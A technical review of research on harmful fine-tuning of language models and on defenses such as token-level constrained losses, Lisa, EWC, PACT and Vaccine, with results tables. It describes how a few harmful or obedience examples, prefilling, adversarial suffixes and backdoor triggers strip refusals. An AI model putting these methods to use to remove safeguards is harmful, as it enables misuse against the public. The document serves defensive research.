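# Tamper-resistant safety training for open-weight language models

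## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and what a defense must achieve

A large language model is a function that takes in text and returns, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. Most of the models that matter here have billions of them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface (API), as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or publish them, as Meta did with Llama-2 in 2023. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

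Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes hazardous material. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The safety part of this second phase is called refusal training. It can use supervised examples, in which a harmful request is followed by a refusal, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Researchers call the resulting model safety-aligned.

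Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from existing weights. It can adjust all of them or only a small number. Adjusting fewer takes less compute, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, credit such methods with making fine-tuning feasible for individual developers. The best known is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. To a weight matrix of n rows and n columns, it adds a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin matrices that are n by r and r by n, and trains only those two. With n at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

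Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals as well as train them in. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests or regain hazardous knowledge. It is the main form of tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard still works after an attack with a stated budget of training steps, data and compute, while the model remains useful.

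### The findings of 2023

At least five research groups reported in October and November 2023 that a little fine-tuning removes refusals, according to the dates in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, one of these groups, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its published weights. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers graded 5, changed as follows.

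| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 non-toxic examples that train obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

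Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama-2 on them took five gradient steps, or adjustments of the weights. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had largely stopped refusing rather than memorized a few forbidden answers. The moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged none of the obedience examples, so providers may not be able to solve the problem by screening uploads.

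Fine-tuning on datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly does less damage to safety, but developers can cause it with no bad intent. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the effects of earlier training, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the damage to the training objective, which rewards complying with the task but not preserving safety. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are old models, but Li and colleagues found in 2026 that purely benign samples can still compromise instruction-tuned models.

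### Safety training a few tokens deep

Developers put thousands or even millions of data points into safety tuning, and a handful of fine-tuning steps undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced much of this asymmetry to safety training acting mainly on the first few tokens of a response. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer equals the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor can stay at one, in which case the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as before once the first token is written.

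Aligned models come close to this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Google's Gemma-7B dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from pretraining that a refusal naturally follows such a phrase. Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and base models token by token along harmful answers, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

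Neither common form of refusal training discourages the shortcut. Human annotators write responses that refuse from the first word, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts out harmful and then breaks off. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own responses, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would lower its reward.

This is also why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. The fine-tuning loss at each position is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the training token. An aligned model assigns very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss and gradient are largest at the first few positions, and early updates change the model most there. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after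 four and 87.9% after six.

Shallowness is probably not the whole explanation, however. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of the same model with deeper safety training, using 256 examples that switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of harmful text, plus ordinary instructions to protect its general abilities. They tested it against prefilling, an attack in which someone who controls the decoding supplies the start of the answer. With five harmful tokens supplied, the attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original model. The new model's win rate against a reference model was slightly lower, at 49.5% compared with 51.8% for the original. It also lost less safety under benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke it, though in several cases with a lower success rate.

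Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 to 9.0 across three models, from 3.3 under a standard preference-training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses probes to read the model's internal state. When the probes read that state at an inserted marker of the kind that opens the assistant's turn, they separate harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response grows longer. The signal is far weaker at the generated tokens themselves. This suggests that the model holds a usable signal of harm well past the opening of the response, and that ordinary safety training makes little use of it there.

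### Who controls what after release

A defender's options against harmful fine-tuning depend on who runs the training. With a fine-tuning service, the user supplies data, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, the attacker has the weights and chooses the data, objective, optimizer and number of steps.

| Under whose control | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight release |
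|---|---|---|
| Weights before the user's training | Defender | Defender |
| Training data | User supplies it; defender can filter, alter or add to it | Attacker |
| Objective, optimizer, number of steps | Defender | Attacker |
| Tests and repairs after training | Defender | Attacker |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Defender | Attacker |

The user of a fine-tuning service may not be hostile. Huang and colleagues consider careless users more common, and they model the uploaded data as a dataset in which some share p, possibly zero, is harmful. A provider can respond in several ways, such as mixing safety examples into the user's data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced the resulting harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original 1.8%. But someone training a downloaded model can leave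 the safety examples out.

Researchers sort defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses change the model before its release. Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the later training run, for example through curated safety data or an extra loss term; Qi and colleagues proposed one that keeps the first few output tokens close to the aligned model's. Post-fine-tuning defenses repair a model whose safety has already degraded, by realigning it or editing its weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning defenses assume central control over training. After an open release, nobody has that control, and an attacker has no reason to apply a defense. An alignment-stage defense is already in the weights when the attacker downloads them, so only this type can work both with and without central control, although Hossain and colleagues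 found that current ones largely fail under systematic attack. Huang and colleagues add an earlier stage, filtering the pretraining text, whose effects also remain in the released weights.

No defense can stop an attacker with unlimited means, who could train a new model from scratch, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes a limit on compute, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, and excludes attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) lets the attacker control the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), but also assumes a limited training budget.

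### The four immunization conditions

The early defense papers had no common definition of success, so a method could look effective even if it ruined the model or stopped only the attack its designers had tried. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposed four conditions for a successful defense. In its setup, the attacker trains the model on a harmful dataset for up to a budgeted number of steps. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, the highest value it will accept.

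The first condition is resistance, which can be strong or weak. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness stays at or below the threshold no matter how many training steps the attacker runs. Under weak resistance, the attacker would eventually cross the threshold, so the defender tries to maximize the number of steps this takes and succeeds if it exceeds the number the attacker can run. A finite experiment can only support the weak form. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that the field has no reliable certificate that alignment survives local fine-tuning.

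Stability requires that the immunized model, before any attack, perform about as well as the original on a reference set of harmless tasks. It should also be no easier to jailbreak with prompts than the original.

A defense must generalize because the defender will not have the attacker's data. The defense must hold against an attack that uses none of the defender's harmful examples. In the easier, in-domain case, the defender's and attacker's examples involve the same kind of harm, such as toxic text. In the cross-domain case, the defender might train against toxic text while the attacker fine-tunes on answers to harmful questions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves open how much generalization to expect across domains.

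The last condition, trainability, protects legitimate users. When fine-tuned on a harmless dataset, the immunized model should reach about the same performance as the original in the same number of steps, within a small tolerance. The condition is optional, since an untrainable model would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. But many people download open weights to adapt them, and a defense that blocked all adaptation would give well-meaning users a reason to look for ways around it.

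How much a defense must achieve depends on the harmfulness threshold. A strict threshold is the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before the attack. A looser standard requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accepts this looser standard as a research goal but does not call meeting it a defense. Terminology also varies. Huang and colleagues use "stability" to mean performance on the user's own task after fine-tuning, which is closer to "trainability" in the original scheme.

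Resistance alone is easy to achieve. As Tamirisa and colleagues observe, a developer could overwrite the weights with random noise. An attacker would then have to repeat pretraining to recover any hazardous knowledge, which would exceed any compute budget considered here, but the model would also be useless. Every resistance result should therefore be reported with a measure of the model's remaining capabilities.

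Harmfulness scores can also mislead, because a model can score high without having anything useful to offer an attacker. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a randomly initialized model on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer samples. Its score from a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.00 to as much as 0.86, higher than a Llama-2 chat model reached under the same attack. The random model had learned to mimic its training text.

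### Refusing and not knowing

A model can fail to help with a dangerous request because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues treat these as separate goals and test them separately. They call the first harmful request refusal and the second weaponization knowledge restriction, in which the safeguard keeps the model from producing expert-level text in hazardous fields. The difference matters for tampering because refusal leaves the knowledge in place. Rosati and colleagues cite probing studies in which safety training displaced harmful capabilities without replacing them, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

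A model whose knowledge has been suppressed can look like one that lacks it until someone attacks the model. Unlearning methods train a finished model to perform badly on a hazardous subject, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that earlier work had reversed both these safeguards and refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning. Even a real lack of knowledge would prevent only some harms. It may help with weapons, where expertise is scarce, but a model can write harassment without rare facts, so preventing that kind of harm depends on refusal.

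### Measures of harm and usefulness

The usual measure for refusals is the harmful score, the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe. The prompts, the attack data and the classifier often come from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with safe and harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under attack. Huang and colleagues found that papers use these names loosely and grade answers in different ways. Some count the answers that a moderation model flags, some have GPT-4 score answers out of five, and some search answers for set phrases. Rosati and colleagues average the classifier's scores, while others count flagged answers. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when they have the same name.

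StrongREJECT grades more finely, scoring each answer between 0 and 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues chose it as their main measure of harm because its evaluator agrees closely with human annotators.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous information, rather than the information itself, on the assumption that a model lacking the related knowledge will also lack the dangerous information. Forget accuracy is accuracy on the hazardous knowledge to be suppressed. Guessing yields 25%, so a successful safeguard should keep a model near that figure even after an attack. Retain accuracy is accuracy on the knowledge to be kept.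 Tamirisa and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a question-answering test that spans 57 subjects, leaving out the subject they want the model to lose.

Studies of the fine-tuning service setting usually report fine-tune accuracy, the model's accuracy on the user's task after training. Typical tasks are SST2, in which the model classifies sentences as positive or negative, and GSM8K, in which it solves math problems with numerical answers.

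Hossain and colleagues use a 560-question subset of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to check that an attacked model is still useful. They count an attack only if the MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% from its pre-tampering level. When it fell by more than 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

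## Constraining the fine-tuning objective

In one family of defenses, the fine-tuning provider minimizes a modified loss that lets the model learn the customer's task but limits how far it moves from its safety-aligned starting point. These defenses rely on the provider's control over the loss and assume a weak attacker, who can choose only the training examples.

### Limiting the change in each token

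Ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, so Qi and colleagues reasoned in their 2024 paper that a provider could preserve it by holding those tokens in place. Let rₜ be the probability that the model assigns to the training token at position t, divided by the one that the original aligned model assigns to the same token. The constrained loss is

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log rₜ)

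Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient of this loss is the standard gradient for each token, multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2(1 − σ(βₜ · log rₜ))

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so log rₜ is 0, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the training token becomes more probable than it was under the aligned model, the weight falls toward zero and further examples have less effect. A larger β makes this happen sooner. If the token becomes less probable than under the aligned model, the weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2.

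Suppose training has multiplied a token's probability by about 7.4, so that log r = 2. With β = 2, the weight is 2(1 − σ(4)), or about 0.04, and training on that token has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, it is 2(1 − σ(0.2)), or about 0.90. The two weights differ by a larger factor for the changes that matter most to safety. If the aligned model gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.001, an attacker must multiply it by 500 to reach 0.5. By then the weight has dropped to about 0.000008 with β = 2, but only to 0.70 with β = 0.1.

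Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. This schedule protects the opening, where the model refuses or complies, and leaves the later tokens almost free to change, since they carry most of what the customer wants the model to learn. Neither 0.1 nor 2 worked when applied to every token. With β = 0.1, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still gave an attack success rate of 86.2%. With β = 2, the rate was 0.5%, but fine-tuning on the math problems of GSM8K left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an accuracy of 2.1%, down from 25.5% before any fine-tuning.

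The main experiments used three attacks, each with 100 or 200 examples and 25 passes over the data. One used harmful examples and another used obedience examples, both like those from 2023. The third planted a backdoor, so that the model would comply only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned on three harmless tasks: summarizing dialogues (Samsum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and GSM8K. They scored the first two by word overlap with a reference answer and GSM8K by accuracy.

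| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard → constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, standard → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Attack success | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | Attack success | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | Attack success | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| Samsum | Attack success | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
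| Samsum | Task score | 51.7% → 50.1% | 51.5% → 51.9% |
| SQL Create Context | Attack success | 15.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | Task score | 99.1% → 98.5% | 99.2% → 98.6% |
| GSM8K | Attack success | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |
| GSM8K | Task score | 41.7% → 37.4% | 63.3% → 63.6% |

The capability cost was small except for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where the constraint gave up about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

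These figures overstate what the loss achieves alone. Because every weight starts at 1, the first few steps are almost unconstrained and can break the safety training before the limit takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of the constrained runs, but not of the standard runs in the table. Without this warm-up, the harmful-examples attack succeeded against the constrained loss 29.1% of the time rather than 4.6%. Warm-up alone did not help against that attack, which succeeded 89.4% of the time, so the loss is still needed when the data is harmful. On harmless data, warm-up alone reduced the attack success rate for Llama-2 from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on SQL Create Context, which is nearly all of the improvement in the table.

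A mismatch in how answers begin may explain why a gentle start helps careless customers so much. Aligned models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in task datasets often skip them. This produces very large gradients on the first tokens, which Qi and colleagues suspect also disrupt refusals. Ten steps on SQL Create Context raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6%, and the full run of more than 600 steps took it only to 14.9%.

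Qi and colleagues used single machines with four A100 or H100 GPUs, but don't report how much extra compute a constrained run takes. The loss uses the aligned model's probability for every training token, which adds at least one forward pass per example. The provider can store these probabilities and reuse them on later passes over the data.

### Training refusals that begin partway through an answer

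The same paper's method for deepening refusals works differently, since the developer applies it before release and its effects stay in the weights. Each safety example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model receives the request followed by the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100.

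The full objective gives this refusal loss a weight of 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to a standard loss on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers. Qi and colleagues made ten passes over 256 safety examples, with 16 of them and 64 ordinary examples in each batch. That comes to about 160 updates, which is little training for a developer to run, although the paper reports no running time. Capability fell slightly, as measured by win rate.

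The method helped considerably against attacks that don't change the weights. Starting the answer with 40 harmful tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original model. Adversarial suffixes, strings that an optimizer finds and appends to a request, succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Searching over sampling settings for the worst answer succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 54.9%.

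Standard fine-tuning on the harmful examples still raised the deepened model's attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The obedience examples raised it to 53.9% and the backdoor attack to 80.0%, while harmless fine-tuning on Samsum left it at 2.1%. Deeper refusals therefore help prevent harmless fine-tuning from accidentally weakening safety, but offer little protection from an attacker with 100 examples. Combining them with the constrained loss gave no consistent improvement over the constrained loss alone.

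### Lisa and elastic weight consolidation

Another way to keep a model safe during fine-tuning is to keep training it on safety data. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) began with a simple version, in which the provider alternates between steps on its own safety data and steps on the customer's data. With 10% of the customer's data harmful, standard fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 steps of each kind reduced the score only to 46.0, and using 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps reduced it only to 48.4.

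Huang and colleagues attributed this to drift. During a long run on the customer's data, the weights move far from where the safety phase left them, toward a point that suits only one of the two datasets. Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, adds a penalty to both phases:

(ρ/2) · ‖w − w′‖²

Here w is the current weights, w′ is the weights at the last switch between phases, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. Each phase can still reduce its own loss, but the penalty rises more steeply the further the weights move from w′. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure converges to a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel if ρ is large enough. The proof covers only the training losses and does not bound the harmful score on new requests.

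Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses a similar penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks as it learned new ones. The original version penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance to the earlier task. Huang and colleagues describe a simpler form for defending against harmful fine-tuning, in which the provider adds to the loss the plain squared distance between the current weights and the aligned weights. EWC keeps the same reference weights for the whole run, while Lisa updates them at every switch.

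The following results are for Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples for the sentiment task SST2. They are averages over five runs in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples were harmful.

| Training rule | Harmful score | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Safety data mixed in (VLGuard) | 43.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 46.1 | 95.2% |
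| Penalty without safety data | 32.5 | 87.0% |
| Lisa | 39.6 | 94.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 42.9 | 18.2% |

EWC's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way task, so the fine-tuned model was probably failing to give a valid label. A weaker penalty would presumably have preserved more task accuracy and less of the safety training. Lisa has a milder version of the same trade-off. With 10% harmful data, raising ρ from 1 to 10 reduced its harmful score from 40.9 to 36.3 and its accuracy from 95.1% to 94.5%.

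Lisa's harmful scores look high because the model already scored about 34 before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had aligned the base model themselves, using 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. With 10% harmful data, standard fine-tuning raised the score to 51.6 and Lisa raised it to 40.2, so Lisa prevented roughly two thirds of the increase. When all the customer's data was harmful, Lisa still kept the score to 44.1, compared with 52.6 for standard fine-tuning.

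The effect was less consistent on harder tasks. On GSM8K, Lisa reduced the average harmful score of three models from 51.0 to 36.2. Accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 6.6% to 2.4% for an OPT model, the smallest of the three, but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B.

Lisa added little overhead to each run. A thousand steps took 125.1 seconds with Lisa and 115.5 with standard fine-tuning, an increase of 8.3%, and memory use rose from 48.0 to 51.1 GB. The penalty's overhead depends on the number of trainable weights rather than the amount of data. However, a tenth of Lisa's steps go to safety data, so a provider that wants the usual number of steps on the customer's task would need closer to 20% more time. Huang and colleagues give no time or memory figures for EWC. They also point out that the provider incurs the overhead again for every customer.

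### Newer constraints

Newer methods differ mainly in what they constrain. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) frames the goal as minimizing the task loss while keeping the attack success rate on harmful prompts below a threshold. Measuring that rate throughout training would require generating and grading answers at every step, so in practice a method has to constrain something that takes less compute to measure. Qi and colleagues constrain early token probabilities, Huang and colleagues constrain the distance between weights, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* constrains weights and activations together.

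Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, argue that limits on the weights are too coarse and make it harder for the model to learn the customer's task. Their method, PACT, constrains particular tokens wherever they appear in the answer. To find these tokens, they compared an aligned model with its base version on harmful questions and selected the 50 whose probability safety training had raised most. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Blocking these tokens in a base model raised its attack success rate from 33.5% to 41.5%, while blocking 50 random ones left it at 34.0%. Boosting the safety tokens cut the rate to 0.5%, but this result is less informative because a model pushed toward "cannot" would probably refuse many harmless requests too.

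During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes the model for departing from the aligned model's probabilities on these tokens, with the largest penalties on the most safety-relevant ones. However, the aligned model itself becomes less likely to refuse when its context includes part of a harmful training answer. PACT therefore computes the aligned model's probabilities twice at each position, once with the customer's prompt and once without, and shifts between the two results depending on how uncertain the model appears. This adds two passes through the aligned model to the normal training step. Wang and colleagues tested four model families with up to 10% harmful data. They report attack success rates of 5.75–9.27% on StrongREJECT and 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with task accuracy comparable to standard fine-tuning.

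In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) object to controlling averages, as most methods do. If fine-tuning raises the loss by 1 on ten of 100 safe answers and leaves the rest unchanged, the average increase is only 0.1, although a tenth of the prompts have become much less safe. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit to α the share of safety examples whose loss increases by more than a threshold τ.

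A count of violations changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces each violation with a smooth upper bound. The experiments used max(1 + 10(Δ − τ), 0), where Δ is the increase in an example's loss, with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. At every step, the provider checks whether the customer's gradient would move the model toward breaking the limit too quickly. If so, it subtracts just enough of the safety gradient to prevent this. Otherwise, it takes an ordinary step.

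With these settings, the bound reduces to max(10Δ, 0), so the average of max(Δ, 0) may not exceed 0.005. This condition is much stricter than the stated goal. It again constrains an average, but improvements on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. The guarantee also requires exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen-3.5 models, using 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed seven earlier defenses. Each step needs a second gradient, computed on safety data, which roughly doubles the computation if the safety and fine-tuning batches are the same size.

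In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel and Maji (2026) vary the strength of the constraint during fine-tuning, restricting updates according to a continuous estimate of safety risk. The method relies on their finding that harmful intent can be detected from a model's activations before it generates any text. They report preserved alignment and competitive task performance on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that do not adapt. The Lisa results are consistent with this, since its fixed penalty improved safety but reduced accuracy.

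### When the attacker runs the training

All of these constraints are part of the fine-tuning procedure and do not change the weights that a developer has already released. Someone who downloads those weights can fine-tune them with the standard loss, and the attack then succeeds as often as in the unconstrained runs.

Publishing the constrained loss as the recommended way to fine-tune the model would not help either. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper about image-generating models, observes that it is hard to make users follow any particular algorithm, dataset or protocol, especially once they have the weights. A provider that runs constrained fine-tuning but gives the customer the finished weights has the same problem, because the customer can fine-tune the model again.

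The constraints are still useful to services that keep the weights. A provider can combine them with filters on the uploaded data, since filters always miss some harmful examples. Huang and colleagues used a moderation model that labels 7.71% of harmful examples harmless. Across uploads that were 10% to 100% harmful, the average harmful score was 39.1 with filtering alone and 34.2 with filtering followed by Lisa, which is about the model's score before fine-tuning. However, the filter, the harmful examples and the grader all came from BeaverTails, and a real service would face less familiar data. Qi and colleagues also warn that attackers may adapt to their constraint, and Li and colleagues found that a defense confined to one phase of the fine-tuning process rarely stops attacks from another.

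Developers who adapt open-weight models for their own products can use the same methods to avoid damaging the safety training by accident. The constraint is voluntary for them, and they can switch back to the standard loss by changing a line of code. Huang and colleagues themselves prefer a defense at the alignment stage, for both cost and security reasons, but expect it to be technically harder.

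## Aligning the model to withstand perturbations: Vaccine and Booster

The alignment-stage defenses Vaccine and Booster change a model's safety training so that later training on harmful data does less damage. Neither requires any change to the later fine-tuning, and the developer does the extra computation only once, however many customers fine-tune the model.

Vaccine and Booster are designed to defend against a weak attacker, a customer of a fine-tuning service who mixes some harmful examples into an otherwise benign dataset. The provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the benign ones and must finish alignment before any customer's data arrives.

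### Harmful embedding drift

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding, which the next layer takes as input. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how harmful fine-tuning changes these embeddings. They aligned Llama-2-7B by supervised training on harmful prompts with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on the SST2 sentiment task with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. Finally, they reran the original safety examples through the model and computed how far the attention layers' outputs had moved.

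The distance grew with the share of harmful data. Huang and colleagues call this harmful embedding drift. It arises because fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, so the layer's output for an input x drifts by ΔWx, from Wx to Wx + ΔWx.

Huang and colleagues infer that drift breaks the alignment, because a shifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt. Their measurements show only that drift, harmful answers and the loss on the safety examples rise together. Training that changes a model's answers has to change some embeddings, so drift could be a symptom rather than the cause. A better test is to train a model to tolerate drift and see whether it stays safer.

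### Training against the worst perturbation

Vaccine adds artificial drift during alignment and trains the model to give safe answers in spite of it. The objective is

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(w, ε)

Here w is the model's weights, L is the average loss on the safety examples, and ε is a set of perturbations, one for each layer's embedding. The inner maximization finds the perturbations, with combined size at most ρ, that make the safe answers least likely. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under those perturbations.

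Huang and colleagues solve the inner problem approximately. For small perturbations, the loss rises by about the sum of εₗ · gₗ over all layers, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of layer l. This sum is largest when the perturbations point in the same direction as the gradients:

εₗ = ρ · gₗ / √(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … )

Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4, and ρ is 10. The total gradient norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the perturbations have norms 10 × 3/5 = 6 and 10 × 4/5 = 8. Their combined norm is √(6² + 8²) = 10, the maximum allowed. The layer to which the loss is more sensitive receives the larger perturbation.

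Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers forward and backward through the model, to get the gradient for each layer's embedding.
2. Compute each layer's perturbation from the formula.
3. Run the same batch forward again, adding the perturbations to the layers' outputs, and then backward, to get the gradient for the weights.
4. Update the weights with this second gradient.

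The finished model contains no perturbations and runs at its usual speed. Vaccine also needs no harmful answers, only safe ones.

### How much Vaccine helps

In the main tests, the developer used LoRA to align Llama-2-7B on 2,000 safety examples. The simulated customer then uploaded 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful by default, and the provider fine-tuned the model on them for 20 epochs. Huang and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model on 500 harmful prompts it had not seen.

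| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment → Vaccine | SST2 accuracy, ordinary alignment → Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 → 42.4 | 94.2% → 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8 → 42.2 | 94.4% → 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6 → 42.8 | 94.8% → 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2 → 48.2 | 94.4% → 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0 → 56.6 | 94.2% → 95.0% |

Vaccine's advantage peaks at 9.8 points when 5% of the data is harmful, then shrinks to 7.0 points at 10% and 3.4 points at 20%. Huang and colleagues argue that high shares of harmful data are less common because a provider's ordinary screening would catch them more easily. As intended, the Vaccine model's embeddings drifted less than the ordinary model's.

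A harmful score of 48.2 is still high, since it means the model gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful prompts. Most of the problem existed before the attack, because the Vaccine model already scored 43.8 before the customer's training began. The alignment data probably explains this. *Booster* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) and *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with an enriched set of refusals, and ordinary alignment then scored only about 1 after harmless fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine reduced the score from 33.7 to 28.3 in *Booster* and from 30.9 to 23.8 in *Targeted Vaccine*. Its advantage is fairly steady, at 5 to 7 points in three setups, although the three research teams overlap.

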